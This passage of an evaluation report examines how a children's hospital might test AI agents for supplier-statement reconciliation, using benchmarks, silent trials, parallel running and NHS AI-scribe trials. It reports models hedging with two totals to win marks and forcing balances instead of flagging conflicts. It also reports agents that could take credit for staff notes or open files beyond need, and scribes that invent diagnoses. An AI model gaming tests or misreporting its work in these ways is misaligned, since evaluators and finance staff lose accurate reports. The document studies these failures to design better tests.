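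Checking and retrying can considerably raise the chance of an error-free job. Suppose each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a check catches 80 percent of the errors, and the agent retries once after a caught error with the same chance of success. The success rate for each step is then 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988. Over 20 steps, the chance of an error-free job rises from 36 percent to about 79 percent. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first, which is optimistic if the agent misread a blurred number and has to read it again.

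*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested one such check. Models received bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and had to produce accounting entries and a balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, a program recalculated the balance sheet from the model's entries and reported any differences, and the model could then revise its answer once. This raised scores by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families.

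The same feedback made some models worse at noticing that documents contradicted each other. Among the smaller models, correct detection fell by 13 to 52 points. A model asked to fix the totals may force an answer when it should report a conflict. That would be a serious side effect in supplier reconciliation, because the finance team wants to find those conflicts. GOSH would need to test any automatic check on statements with real contradictions as well as on statements that should balance.

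Testers can measure consistency by running the same task several times and counting it as solved only if every run succeeds. In the July results from Benchek and colleagues, the best model on this measure solved 2.6 percent of the accounting tasks on all eight runs. Another model solved 21.5 percent at least once in eight runs. A supplier's demonstration is more likely to reflect the second figure, because a salesperson can choose which run to show.

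Results from APEX-Agents are much better. According to Bennett and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3 percent of tasks on all four of its runs. The best single-run score of any model was 68.6 percent. If every task had that chance of success on each run, an agent would solve only about 22 percent of them all four times (0.686⁴ = 0.22). So agents mostly succeed on the same tasks each time and fail on the same ones, which helps a hospital decide which work to give them. But running an agent twice and comparing the answers will miss many of its errors, because it will often fail both times.

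Some inconsistency remains. Bennett and colleagues found that a model would sometimes search the emails for a missing detail on one run but not on the next. A hospital could reduce this by having the software run the search every time instead of leaving the choice to the model.

### Whether the scores are too low or too high

Benchmarks may well understate what current agents can do. Mercor started with 599 tasks for APEX-Accounting, found that leading models scored consistently high on them, and kept only the hardest companies. The 56.4 percent score therefore comes from work selected because agents found it difficult. Ordinary supplier statements might be much easier.

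Some failures also come from errors in the test. When Styles and Miller corrected errors in WorkBench, GPT-4's score rose from 49 to 57 percent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes similar repairs to Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line computing. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15 percent to above 50 percent, mainly because the old scoring programs had rejected valid solutions. Some of the other Terminal-Bench repairs lowered scores. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) traces some failures in a data-processing test to answer keys that don't match any reasonable reading of the task.

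An agent's set-up can affect its results more than the choice of model. Steel.dev reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8 percent of HealthAdminBench tasks when it worked from screenshots, and 51.9 percent when it worked from a labelled list of buttons and fields. With step-by-step instructions for each task, agents completed more than 90 percent. A hospital that connects an agent directly to its finance system and writes down its procedures could therefore beat the headline scores by a wide margin. But staff can write such instructions only for problems they have foreseen, which usually does not include missing invoices.

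Benchmarks may overstate agents' abilities if models have already seen the answers. WorkBench has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen its tasks and answer keys in training. Results on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, give some idea of how much this could matter. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations and found that the best models of the time were approaching expert quality. In Mercor's November 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3 percent on GDPval's public tasks but 75.8 percent on an extended version with 132 new tasks. The drop is consistent with models having learned some of the public answers, though the new tasks may simply be harder.

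Agents can also gain marks in ways that would be useless at work. In July 2026 Mercor found that some models were hedging, for example by giving two totals when the files supported only one. A finance officer who received two totals would have to do the reconciliation again. The old marking system gave credit if the right answer appeared anywhere. After Mercor changed this, some older models' scores fell by more than 20 percentage points, although most of the newest models' scores did not fall.

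Simulated offices are also tidier than real ones. The WorkBench inbox has 500 emails but no spam or old correspondence. HealthAdminBench leaves out login codes and sessions that time out. Mercor removed 24 accounting tasks in which the agent should have refused or asked for more information, so its benchmark provides little evidence of whether an agent will ask when it should. This is a large omission for reconciliation, which sometimes requires a phone call to the ward.

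These two arguments apply to different kinds of work. The accounting scores are probably too low for routine statements in a system that gives the agent clean data and a written procedure. They are probably too high for unusual cases, because test designers have to remove ambiguity before they can write an answer key. An agent that scored well on routine work would be useful to GOSH, provided it could tell which cases were not routine.

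### What these tests leave open for one hospital

Benchmarks can show whether current agents can do a type of task and which models do it better. HealthAdminBench distinguishes agents fairly well, with statistically significant differences in 33 of 42 comparisons. A low score can also save a hospital the cost of a trial. But *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber et al., 2026) argues that tests of medical agents should also examine the safety of the process and the resources it uses. An agent might produce a correct reconciliation after opening files it had no reason to read, and a test that marked only the final answer would miss this.

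Newer benchmarks are somewhat closer to real work. A task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives the agent six supplier invoices to match against purchase orders and delivery records. The agent has to list every discrepancy and post only the invoices that match in full. In one version, a delivery record changes during the job because someone has rejected part of the goods. In another, the accounting system returns "submitted" after the first posting, and the agent has to open the ledger to find out what happened.

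Even if an agent scored perfectly on that task, GOSH would still need to test it on the hospital's own documents to learn, for example, how it handles a supplier with two account numbers. The hospital also needs to know how its staff will respond to the agent, which tests of an agent working alone cannot measure. For example, a finance officer who has seen six months of correct reports may read the next one less carefully.

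GOSH could answer some of the questions about documents by building a small benchmark. The finance team could collect 200 supplier statements settled in earlier years, including those from awkward suppliers, and agree on the correct answer for each. The agents could then work through every statement eight times. Unlike a public benchmark, the statements would be private, so models would be unlikely to have seen the answers. GOSH could reuse the set whenever Hyland changed the model.

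## What running agents alongside staff can show

In parallel running, a new system does the same work as the existing process, and the organisation compares the results while still relying on the existing process. Companies have long changed payroll software this way, running the old and new systems together for a month or two and comparing the payslips before they switch the old one off. At GOSH, the finance team and the agent reconcile the same supplier statements. This tests the agent on whatever the hospital's suppliers send, which a benchmark does not.

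### Silent trials in medicine

The closest medical equivalent is the silent trial, in which an AI system works on current patients while the clinicians treating them cannot see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, describe it as building the system into a hospital's working software without affecting care. Besides accuracy, a silent trial can test data security, how well the system fits with existing work and the threshold at which it should raise an alert. McCradden and colleagues think hospitals use the method too little and too narrowly.

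Melissa McCradden leads an international project to write standards for these trials, for administrative tools as well as clinical ones. The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* quotes her calling the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard", a description based on her experience at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. She wants hospitals to use this stage to find the tools that don't work, before they spend money on introducing them.

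Published silent trials are rare. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, screened 628 records for studies of clinical AI after the development stage and kept 18, only a few of which had withheld the AI's output from clinicians. They excluded 12 articles because the AI was non-clinical or purely administrative, so their review offers little evidence on software like GOSH's. They also cite a 2026 review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use many names for silent trials, report them in different ways and have no formal guidance to follow. Hospitals probably run more of these trials than they publish, since a hospital that quietly drops a failed tool has little reason to write it up.

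### Two trials in children's hospitals

GOSH has run its own silent trial. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts from a child's first day in hospital whether the stay will be short (one to three days) or long (four or more). Shankar Sridharan and Shiren Patel co-authored the paper, so the hospital's digital leaders already know the method.

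The researchers developed the model on the records of 1,522 heart patients from 2021 to 2023, keeping back 302 of them for a test in which it was right 88 percent of the time. From January to June 2024 it ran silently on 1,052 new admissions. When the researchers compared its predictions with how long each child actually stayed, accuracy had fallen to about 78 percent.

The model's error rate rose from 12 percent in the earlier test to 22 percent in the silent test, so Rigny and colleagues seem generous in calling the results consistent. Their figures also imply that about 63 percent of the stays were long, so always guessing "long" would have been right about 63 percent of the time. The model beat that guess, but by much less than a bed manager would expect from the headline accuracy of 88 percent.

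A trial at the Hospital for Sick Children went much worse at first. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery. In development, its area under the curve was 0.90, meaning it had a 90 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Random guessing would score 0.50. The silent trial began in August 2020, and the model scored 0.50 on 523 new kidneys. It had labelled every kidney as obstructed, so a report that gave only the share of obstructed kidneys it caught would have shown 100 percent.

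The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more obstructions on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the score to only 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs, which gave the model slightly different input even after the same processing. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85, and the retrained model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

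An agent's accuracy could drop if a supplier starts sending photographs of its statements instead of PDFs. No clinician would think to ask about file formats, and an accountant probably wouldn't either, but running the agent alongside staff can catch the drop early.

### When the staff are the answer key

To score any system, evaluators need a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. Rigny and colleagues had an unusually good one: the day each child went home, which the model's prediction did not affect. Kwong and colleagues used whether the child eventually had surgery, which depends partly on surgeons' judgement. In a parallel run of supplier reconciliation, the obvious reference standard is the finance team's own result, which can contain mistakes.

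Suppose GOSH runs an agent on 3,000 statement lines, of which 150 contain discrepancies. Staff find 135 of them and raise no false alarms. The agent flags 200 lines.

| | Staff flagged it | Staff did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real discrepancy, agent flagged it | 129 | 14 | 143 |
| Real discrepancy, agent did not | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Sound line, agent flagged it | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| Sound line, agent did not | 0 | 2,793 | 2,793 |

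The agent's score depends on whether the evaluators compare it with the staff or with the truth.

| Measure | Against the staff's answers | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies the agent found | 129 of 135 (96%) | 143 of 150 (95%) |
| Agent's flags that were right | 129 of 200 (65%) | 143 of 200 (72%) |
| Discrepancies the staff found | 135 of 135 (100%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |

The agent found eight more discrepancies than the staff did, but the first column makes it look worse than them because it treats the staff's answers as correct. The agent's 14 most useful flags, the ones the finance team had missed, count there as false alarms. No agent can outperform the staff when scored this way. If an agent tends to miss the same discrepancies as the staff, this scoring will also make it look better than it is, because those misses won't be counted.

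GOSH could fix most of this cheaply by having an experienced accountant review only the lines on which the agent and the staff disagree, without knowing who flagged which. The example has 77 such lines (14 + 57 + 6). The review would find the 14 discrepancies that the staff missed and bring the known total to 149.

The last discrepancy is harder to find, because neither the agent nor the staff flagged it. It is somewhere among the 2,794 lines they agree on, and only an independent check of those lines can reveal it. If the accountant checked a random 300 of them, the chance of including it would be about 11 percent.

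Evaluators can estimate how many discrepancies both the agent and the staff missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. If the agent and the staff make their mistakes independently, the expected number that both miss is the number only the staff found, multiplied by the number only the agent found, divided by the number both found. Here that is 6 × 14 ÷ 129, or about 0.65, which is close to the true figure of one. But independence is doubtful in accounts, because a discrepancy that is hard for a person to see, such as one caused by a delivery note filed under the wrong supplier, is probably hard for an agent to see too. The real number will therefore tend to be higher than the estimate, so it is still worth having the accountant check a random sample of the lines on which the agent and the staff agreed.

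Teams outside hospitals have this problem too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74 percent of surveyed teams relied on people to check whether their agents' output was correct, and 52 percent used another AI model as a judge, often alongside people. Some interviewed teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and also checked a random sample of the confident ones. GOSH could likewise check a random sample of the lines that its agent passes as sound.

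### Keeping the two results separate

All of these calculations assume that the staff and the agents work separately. It is unclear from public descriptions of the programme whether the finance team can see the agents' output. If it can, the trial isn't silent and the comparison is much weaker.

If staff in the example see the agent's 200 flags first and, being busy, check only those lines, they will confirm the 143 real discrepancies and dismiss the 57 false alarms. They won't find the seven discrepancies the agent missed, so when it is scored against their findings, it will appear to have caught all 143 of 143. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would therefore raise the agent's score.

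Hiding the output avoids this and can also simplify approval. An evaluation of chest X-ray software in the NHS, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, kept the software's output from radiologists and clinicians. Because patients' care did not change, the trust's governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation. The results later went into the software's safety documents.

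Timing can also let the staff's work affect the agent's result. If a finance officer corrects £680 to £860 on Monday and the agent reads the ledger on Tuesday, the agent will find no discrepancy and the evaluators will record a miss. If the officer leaves a note on the invoice saying "typed wrongly, see supplier's copy" and the agent runs before the correction, it can repeat the note and get credit for an investigation it never did. The evaluators can prevent both errors by giving the agent a copy of the records from before the staff began.

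### How many discrepancies are enough

An agent that misses nothing in a parallel run may still miss things later. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the 95 percent upper limit on its true error rate is about 3 divided by *n*. If the agent had found all 150 discrepancies in the example, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 2 percent.

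The rule gives the true miss rate *p* at which an agent would have only a 5 percent chance of no misses in *n* cases. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting it to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, an agent that misses 2 percent of discrepancies would get through 150 without a miss about 5 percent of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The *n* in this formula is the number of discrepancies, not the number of lines. A report that GOSH had tested the agent on 3,000 lines could be true but misleading, because only the 150 lines with discrepancies would show how often the agent misses one. To bring the upper limit down to 0.5 percent, the hospital would need 600 discrepancies without a miss, or about 12,000 lines at the same discrepancy rate.

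The example's seven misses in 150 give an observed miss rate of 4.7 percent, with a plausible range of about 2 to 9 percent. The agent's lead over the staff is also uncertain. Of the 20 real discrepancies that only one of them found, the agent found 14 and the staff found 6. If both were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 12 percent of the time, so the data are not strong enough to conclude that the agent outperformed the finance team.

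These figures also assume that each discrepancy is a separate test. If 40 of the 150 come from one supplier with an awkward layout, the agent will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, so the effective sample is smaller than 150. Rare errors are even harder to test. A finance office might see a forged change of bank details only once or twice a year, so a parallel run of a few months can't show how an agent handles it. GOSH could plant invented examples in copies of old statements, where they can't cause a real payment.

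Changing the agent during the programme shrinks the sample for each version too. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that hospitals consider revalidating a system after any change to its model, instructions, sources of information or permissions. If Hyland replaced the model halfway through the 3,000 lines, GOSH would have about 75 discrepancies for each version. Even if the newer version made no errors on its share, the upper limit on its error rate would be 4 percent. But if the software were frozen for the whole programme, the model would be out of date by the end. A reasonable compromise would be to allow changes only on fixed dates and rerun each new version on the earlier statements.

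### What a parallel run cannot measure

The agents save no time while both processes are running, because the finance team still does all its usual work and somebody also has to maintain the agents and resolve disagreements between the two processes. By contrast, Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH-led trial of AI scribe technology shows transformative benefits* describes a London trial that could measure how clinicians spent their time because they used the software in real consultations.

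A parallel run can still supply some of the figures for a forecast. Before the Duke Institute for Health Innovation in North Carolina lets a model run silently, it estimates the number of alerts per shift, the time to assess each one, and the cost of each false alarm and each miss, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. If comparing the 3,000 lines by hand takes one minute per line, or 50 hours in total, and dismissing a false alarm takes ten minutes, the agent's 57 false alarms would take 9.5 hours to dismiss, leaving a possible saving of about 40 hours.

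The hospital would get that saving only if staff stopped reading the lines the agent passed, but then its misses would become dangerous. If staff were nervous and kept reading every line, the agent would add 9.5 hours of work. A parallel run can't show which they would do, because staff still carry out the full manual process during it.

It is also hard to predict how well staff and an agent will do together. In the example, the agent found 143 discrepancies and the staff found 135. But more than a quarter of the agent's flags are false, and people who deal with false alarms all day start to dismiss real ones. If staff checking the agent's flags wrongly dismissed one real flag in ten, they would end up with about 129 discrepancies, six fewer than they found without the agent.

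GOSH's heart study took a small step in this direction. After developing their models, Rigny and colleagues showed intensive care clinicians past cases that a related model had judged similar to their new patients, and asked how useful these were. The average score was 4.2 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.4 two weeks later. Because the clinicians were rating usefulness, a low score more naturally suggests that they found the cases of limited use. The researchers argue instead that a middling score is desirable, because a very high one would mean that the clinicians had learned nothing new.

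The third gap is specific to agents. A model that predicts length of stay only produces a prediction, so a silent trial can observe everything it does. An agent is supposed to act and then respond to what happens next. If it emails a supplier about the £2,150 invoice, the supplier might send a copy, dispute the hospital's figures or reply with an invoice for something else. In a parallel run without permission to send email, the agent can only record the message it would have sent. The evaluators can judge whether that message was sensible, but they can't see how the agent would have handled the reply or how much trouble a bad message would have caused.

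A copy of the finance system, disconnected from the bank, would let the agent change records and release pretend payments. This would reveal some harmful actions, such as paying £430 twice, but not what happens afterwards, such as the supplier spending the second £430 and being slow to return it. *AI as an intervention* argues similarly that in medicine a silent trial can measure something close to the outcome doctors care about, but that measuring the effect on patients takes a prospective trial, ideally a randomised one.

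### The stages after parallel running

Researchers broadly agree on the order of the stages that follow a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, sets out six stages. The third is a silent trial, followed by an early study of how clinicians use the tool, a randomised trial, and monitoring in routine use.

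For an accounts agent, the next step would be supervised use, in which staff see the agent's output and approve each action before it happens. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting with limited permissions and a tested fallback in case the agent fails. GOSH could then start measuring how long staff spend on each flag and how often they overrule the agent. A 99 percent approval rate could mean either that the agent is very good or that staff have stopped reading its proposals. Evaluators could tell which by including a few proposals they know to be wrong.

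Supervised use alone can't show whether the agents caused an improvement, because other things change at the same time. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests introducing a system to some groups before others and comparing how each group changes. Suppose the finance team spends 50 hours a month on each of two groups of suppliers, and the agents start with the first. Three months later the first group takes 35 hours and the second takes 45, because several suppliers in both groups have started sending electronic invoices. A before-and-after comparison of the first group would show a saving of 15 hours, but the second group's time fell by 5 hours without the agents, so the agents saved 10.

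That calculation needs a record of how long the work took before the agents were introduced. The guidance advises organisations to document their existing process in advance, and a parallel run is the last good chance to do so. GOSH could record the hours and error rate of its manual reconciliation now, while that process is still in place.

The guidance also recommends that evaluators consider randomised methods first, since software makes it easy to control who gets access and when. GOSH could randomly assign suppliers to manual reconciliation or to reconciliation with an agent. Randomly assigning staff would be less informative, because one hospital's finance team is small and a single very careful officer could skew the result. Even if it randomised suppliers, the hospital would need about 430 discrepancies in each group, or roughly 17,000 statement lines in all, to have an 80 percent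 chance of detecting a rise from 90 to 95 percent in the share of discrepancies found. Someone would also have to recheck lines in both groups independently to find out what each method had missed.

Some of GOSH's own leaders have set a standard that parallel running alone is unlikely to meet. In *NHS TEST*, Sridharan, Peters and colleagues describe a framework for deciding which technologies the NHS should adopt widely. They have so far applied it to AI scribes. Its top rating requires randomised trials, large studies or extensive NHS pilots with enough data to show a real benefit. A lower rating, for use in limited settings, doesn't require a full trial, but the product must still meet at least half of the criteria for operational efficiency and effects on the workforce. A parallel run produces almost no evidence on either. Sridharan and colleagues also complain of "perpetual piloting",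 in which hospitals keep trying new technology without assessing it properly.

If the agents run alongside staff until the end of March 2027, only six or seven monthly rounds of supplier statements will remain before the programme ends in October. That is probably enough time to start supervised use with one group of suppliers after another, provided GOSH chooses the groups before it knows which suppliers the agents handle best.

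## Trials of AI tools in NHS workplaces

Trials in which people use an AI tool in their normal work can measure the time it saves, which a parallel run cannot. GOSH's DRIVE unit led one of the NHS's largest such trials, which tested the AI scribe TORTUS, and Shankar Sridharan was on the team. The trial is therefore a guide to how the hospital might test its agents and report the results.

### From actors to nine London sites

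The full report, GOSH DRIVE's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes testing in stages modelled on drug trials. DRIVE first tried the scribe without patients, and then with professional actors playing them. Next, 11 clinicians piloted it with 98 families in GOSH outpatient clinics. Digital Health's *Ambient voice technology to draft patient letters piloted for NHS use* (2024) dates the early tests at GOSH to between December 2023 and April 2024. The last stage ran from May 2024 to April 2025 at nine London sites, including hospitals, an ambulance service and a GP practice that took part twice.

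| Stage | Size | Share of appointment spent on direct care | Length of appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 48 simulated consultations | Not reported | 26% shorter |
| GOSH clinics | 98 families | 71% before, 80% with scribe | Unchanged |
| London | 2,095 timed consultations | 70.0% before, 86.5% with scribe | 8% shorter |

The time saving in the tests with actors was about three times larger than the one in London. In those tests, the share of clinic notes that reviewers rated good or very good rose from 43 to 100 percent. Note quality did not improve consistently with real families, and the reviewers disagreed so much about what made a good note that DRIVE dropped the scoring before the London stage.

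The London trial's only general measure of the notes' accuracy was clinicians' opinions. In the survey, their satisfaction with the accuracy of notes and letters did not differ significantly with and without the scribe, although the report's executive summary lists better satisfaction with accuracy as a finding. In interviews, clinicians said that the scribe occasionally invented things, including diagnoses, and more often left out negative findings, such as a patient having had no weight loss. One emergency clinician complained that it would "just pluck a number" for how often a child had vomited.

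### A quarter more time with patients

At five of the London sites, observers sat in on appointments and timed what each clinician did. They watched about ten appointments without the scribe and then about ten with it. The median share of the appointment spent on direct care rose by 16.5 percentage points, a relative increase of about 23.5 percent. GOSH (2025) announced this as clinicians spending "nearly a quarter more time with patients".

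The observers measured something slightly different. The 23.5 percent is an increase in the share of the appointment, and the appointments also got shorter. Before the scribe, 70 percent of a typical 18.4-minute appointment was 12.9 minutes. With it, 86.5 percent of 16.9 minutes was 14.6 minutes. So patients got about 1.7 more minutes of direct care, an increase of roughly 13 percent. (Multiplying two medians gives only an approximate answer, but it won't turn 13 percent into 23.)

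The trial also defined direct care narrowly, as talking to or examining the patient without doing anything else, so a doctor who typed while talking was counted as giving indirect care. Part of the increase in direct care therefore comes from doctors having the same conversation without typing. Patients may well prefer that, but their satisfaction did not differ significantly with and without the scribe, despite GOSH's announcement that they reported "greater satisfaction". They were already very satisfied without the scribe, which left little room for improvement, and only about three in ten filled in the survey.

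The 8 percent cut in appointment length excludes work clinicians did after the patient left. Many clinicians correct drafts then, so the cut may overstate the time they saved. Some said that editing used up the time they had saved. But overall, clinicians were happier with the time it took to review their notes, so most of them probably still saved time. Their median score on a standard workload questionnaire also fell, from 5.83 to 5.08 out of 10.

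GOSH usually quotes these results alongside the trial's total of more than 17,000 patient encounters. The observers timed only the 2,095 consultations, about half of them without the scribe. Nobody timed the other 16,384 encounters in the same way, and 7,727 of those came from ten clinicians at the GP practice.

Two thousand consultations is a large enough sample, but the study's design is weaker. The clinicians volunteered, and all of them worked without the scribe first, so other changes over that time could also have affected the results. The analysis covered only 104 of the 120 clinicians who started at the five sites. The rest dropped out or completed too few appointments, and some of them may have disliked the tool. Even so, the rise of about 15 points in direct care is too large for these problems to explain, and it shows that doctors pay more attention to their patients when they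 stop typing.

### One more patient per shift

The best-known result comes from the emergency department at St George's Hospital in south London, where 24 clinicians used the scribe with 4,664 patients. The average number of patients each clinician saw per shift rose from 9.10 to 10.36, which DRIVE reports as an increase of 13.4 percent. The time to write the first note fell from about 12 minutes to 6.

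TORTUS's *47 minutes back per shift. One more patient seen* compares a trial that ran from November 2024 to April 2025 with the three months before it. But the number of patients a doctor sees depends on how many arrive, how ill they are and who else is on duty, all of which change between autumn and winter. The report doesn't give figures for the same months for the 66 of the department's 90 staff who were not using the scribe. Those figures would have shown how much of the rise in patients seen would have happened anyway.

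London Ambulance Service did make a comparison of this kind in its telephone centre, where scribe users assessed 2.3 patients an hour and their colleagues assessed 2.0 in the same month. There were only 11 users, and they may have been quicker to start with. For ambulance crews, the average time on scene before taking a patient to hospital fell from 44 minutes to 41, but the number of patients per shift also fell, by 0.7 percent. Crews that finish early still have to wait for the next call, so the time saved may not let them see more patients.

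### The national projection

GOSH commissioned York Health Economics Consortium, a consultancy, to estimate what the St George's results would be worth if every emergency department in England had them. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The scribe saves each clinician 47 minutes per shift.
2. Clinicians spend 80 percent of that time (37.5 minutes) seeing more patients. The consortium's figures imply 0.84 extra patients per shift, which the announcement rounds up to one.
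3. Each extra patient is worth £323.47, the average cost of an emergency attendance, which makes about £271 per shift.
4. Each clinician works 220 shifts a year, for an annual total of £59,605.
5. England has the equivalent of 11,055 full-time emergency doctors, so the added capacity is worth £658 million a year.

The consortium also values the 47 minutes themselves at a doctor's wage of £93 an hour, which comes to £176 million a year.

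The projection's most quoted figure, 9,259 extra patients a day, is 0.84 multiplied by 11,055. It would be right only if every emergency doctor in England worked that day. If each works 220 days a year, about 60 percent are on duty on an average day, and the figure falls to about 5,600.

The two sums overlap, because time a doctor spends on extra patients can't also count as saved time. If 80 percent of the time goes to extra patients, only 20 percent is left to count as saved, worth about £35 million. TORTUS nevertheless adds the two sums to get £834 million. HSJ's *A&E staff can see 13% more patients with AI, says study* reported "nearly £1bn" of staff time.

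The £323.47 is also an odd measure of benefit. It is what the NHS spends on an average attendance, including services such as nursing and tests, which a scribe doesn't provide. Treating more people would cost the NHS more money. The published summary also doesn't subtract the price of the software, which TORTUS supplied free for the trial.

The most important assumption is in step 2, which turns freed minutes into extra patients. St George's doctors had a full waiting room, so 80 percent isn't absurd. But seeing another patient may also take a free cubicle and a nurse, and saving six minutes at a time is less useful than saving 47 at once. The number of people who fall ill also doesn't rise because doctors have more time, so if the scribe works as hoped, the main effect will be that the same patients wait less. That would be valuable but is hard to price.

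The consortium warns that the data come from one hospital and a small number of clinicians, and that the amount of time doctors reuse may vary. GOSH's announcement gives the national figures without the 80 percent assumption or the warning.

### What randomised trials found

A randomised trial assigns the tool at random, so enthusiasts don't all end up in one group, and a change of season affects both groups. The first two randomised trials of AI scribes appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in late 2025.

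*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a two-month trial that assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time writing notes than the control group. For Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the difference was 1.7 percent, which could easily be chance. Measures of burnout and workload suggested improvement with both scribes. Doctors said that clinically significant mistakes occurred "occasionally".

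The other trial, by Majid Afshar and colleagues, followed 66 clinicians for 24 weeks. Consultant360, a medical news site, reports that the scribe reduced exhaustion but did not significantly improve professional fulfilment. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, gives the saving in documentation time as 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Singh, in *First RCTs of AI Scribing Tech on Clinician Outcomes are Published*, puts the savings across both trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day.

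These figures are well below the 47 minutes per shift at St George's, partly because of how often doctors used the tools. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors chose to use Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits, and the 9.5 percent saving is an average over all visits. If the whole saving came from visits with the scribe, note-writing in those visits took about a third less time. A before-and-after trial of willing users comes closer to measuring what a scribe can do for someone who uses it, but the randomised trial is more useful to a finance director because it measures the effect of giving doctors a scribe, whether or not they use it.

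The time saved at St George's is also greater than in studies of other emergency departments, which are a closer comparison than clinics. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, studied 13 months of use at Stanford. They estimated that a doctor who used the scribe with 20 patients would save about 24 minutes per eight-hour shift. That is a little over a minute per patient, compared with six at St George's. The 2026 review also cites a study of two American emergency departments in which human scribes, who follow the doctor and write the notes, cut documentation time by 36 percent. The reduction at St George's was 52 percent, which would be remarkable if it were repeated elsewhere.

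Time savings may also depend on which patients doctors use the scribe for. *Ambient AI scribes in the ED*, a review on the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, discusses a study in which doctors used the scribe mostly for less serious cases and video consultations, and less for patients who arrived by ambulance or needed an interpreter. A national projection that applies the same average time saving to every patient will be too high if doctors don't use the scribe for difficult cases.

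The best evidence on whether clinicians use the time saved to see more patients comes from a large, non-randomised American study, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. The study compared 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who did not. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review from October 2026, reports that scribe users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and had 0.49 extra visits a week.

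For a clinician who sees patients for 32 hours a week, the saving is about 54 minutes. The extra half a visit takes up perhaps 10 to 15 of those minutes, so roughly a quarter of the saved time went to extra patients. If that share replaced the 80 percent assumed in the York projection, the projected £658 million would fall to about £206 million, with all other assumptions unchanged. A quarter is probably too low for an emergency department, because clinics book their appointments in advance and can't easily fit in one more, but the estimate is at least based partly on a measurement.

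Later research hasn't settled the size of the saving. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review from August 2026, rates the evidence that scribes save documentation time as low in certainty. Its pooled estimate favours scribes, but the range includes no saving. The Health Foundation, a charity, is evaluating scribes in the NHS with a research institute at Cambridge. It also advised on GOSH's trial, but it doesn't sell a scribe or run a hospital.

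### The NHS trial of Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams, where it drafts emails and summarises meetings. These tasks are closer to the office work in GOSH's first phase than those of an AI scribe. In October 2025 the UK government announced the results of a Copilot trial with more than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations, who reported saving an average of 43 minutes a day.

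| Trial | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| GOSH DRIVE, five observed sites | Same clinicians earlier | 1.5 minutes per appointment |
| GOSH DRIVE, St George's | Same department earlier | 47 minutes per shift |
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomised control group | 9.5% of note time with one scribe, no clear saving with the other |
| Afshar and colleagues | Randomised control group | 22 minutes a day |
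| Mass General Brigham | Clinicians without a scribe | 13 minutes per eight patient-hours |
| NHS Copilot | Users' own estimates | 43 minutes a day |

The largest savings in the table come from the trials without a separate comparison group. The tools and jobs differ, so this doesn't prove that the 43-minute figure is wrong. But to estimate a saving, people have to imagine how long the task would have taken without the tool, and they are not very good at it. Someone who gets a summary of a long email chain may count 20 minutes saved, when they would otherwise have just skimmed the last message.

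People can also underestimate the time a tool saves. St George's records showed that note-writing took half as long, but one clinician there told DRIVE's interviewers "I don't think I've saved time" and felt that the trust was simply getting more work out of its doctors. The records and the clinician's remark could both be true, since a doctor who uses the saved time to see more patients has no more free time than before.

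GOSH could avoid relying on estimates for its agents, because finance software can record when an officer opens a supplier's statement and closes the case. Asking staff how they feel about the agents is a poor way to measure time, but it would still be worthwhile because a tool that everyone hates won't stay in use.

### The NHS T.E.S.T. framework

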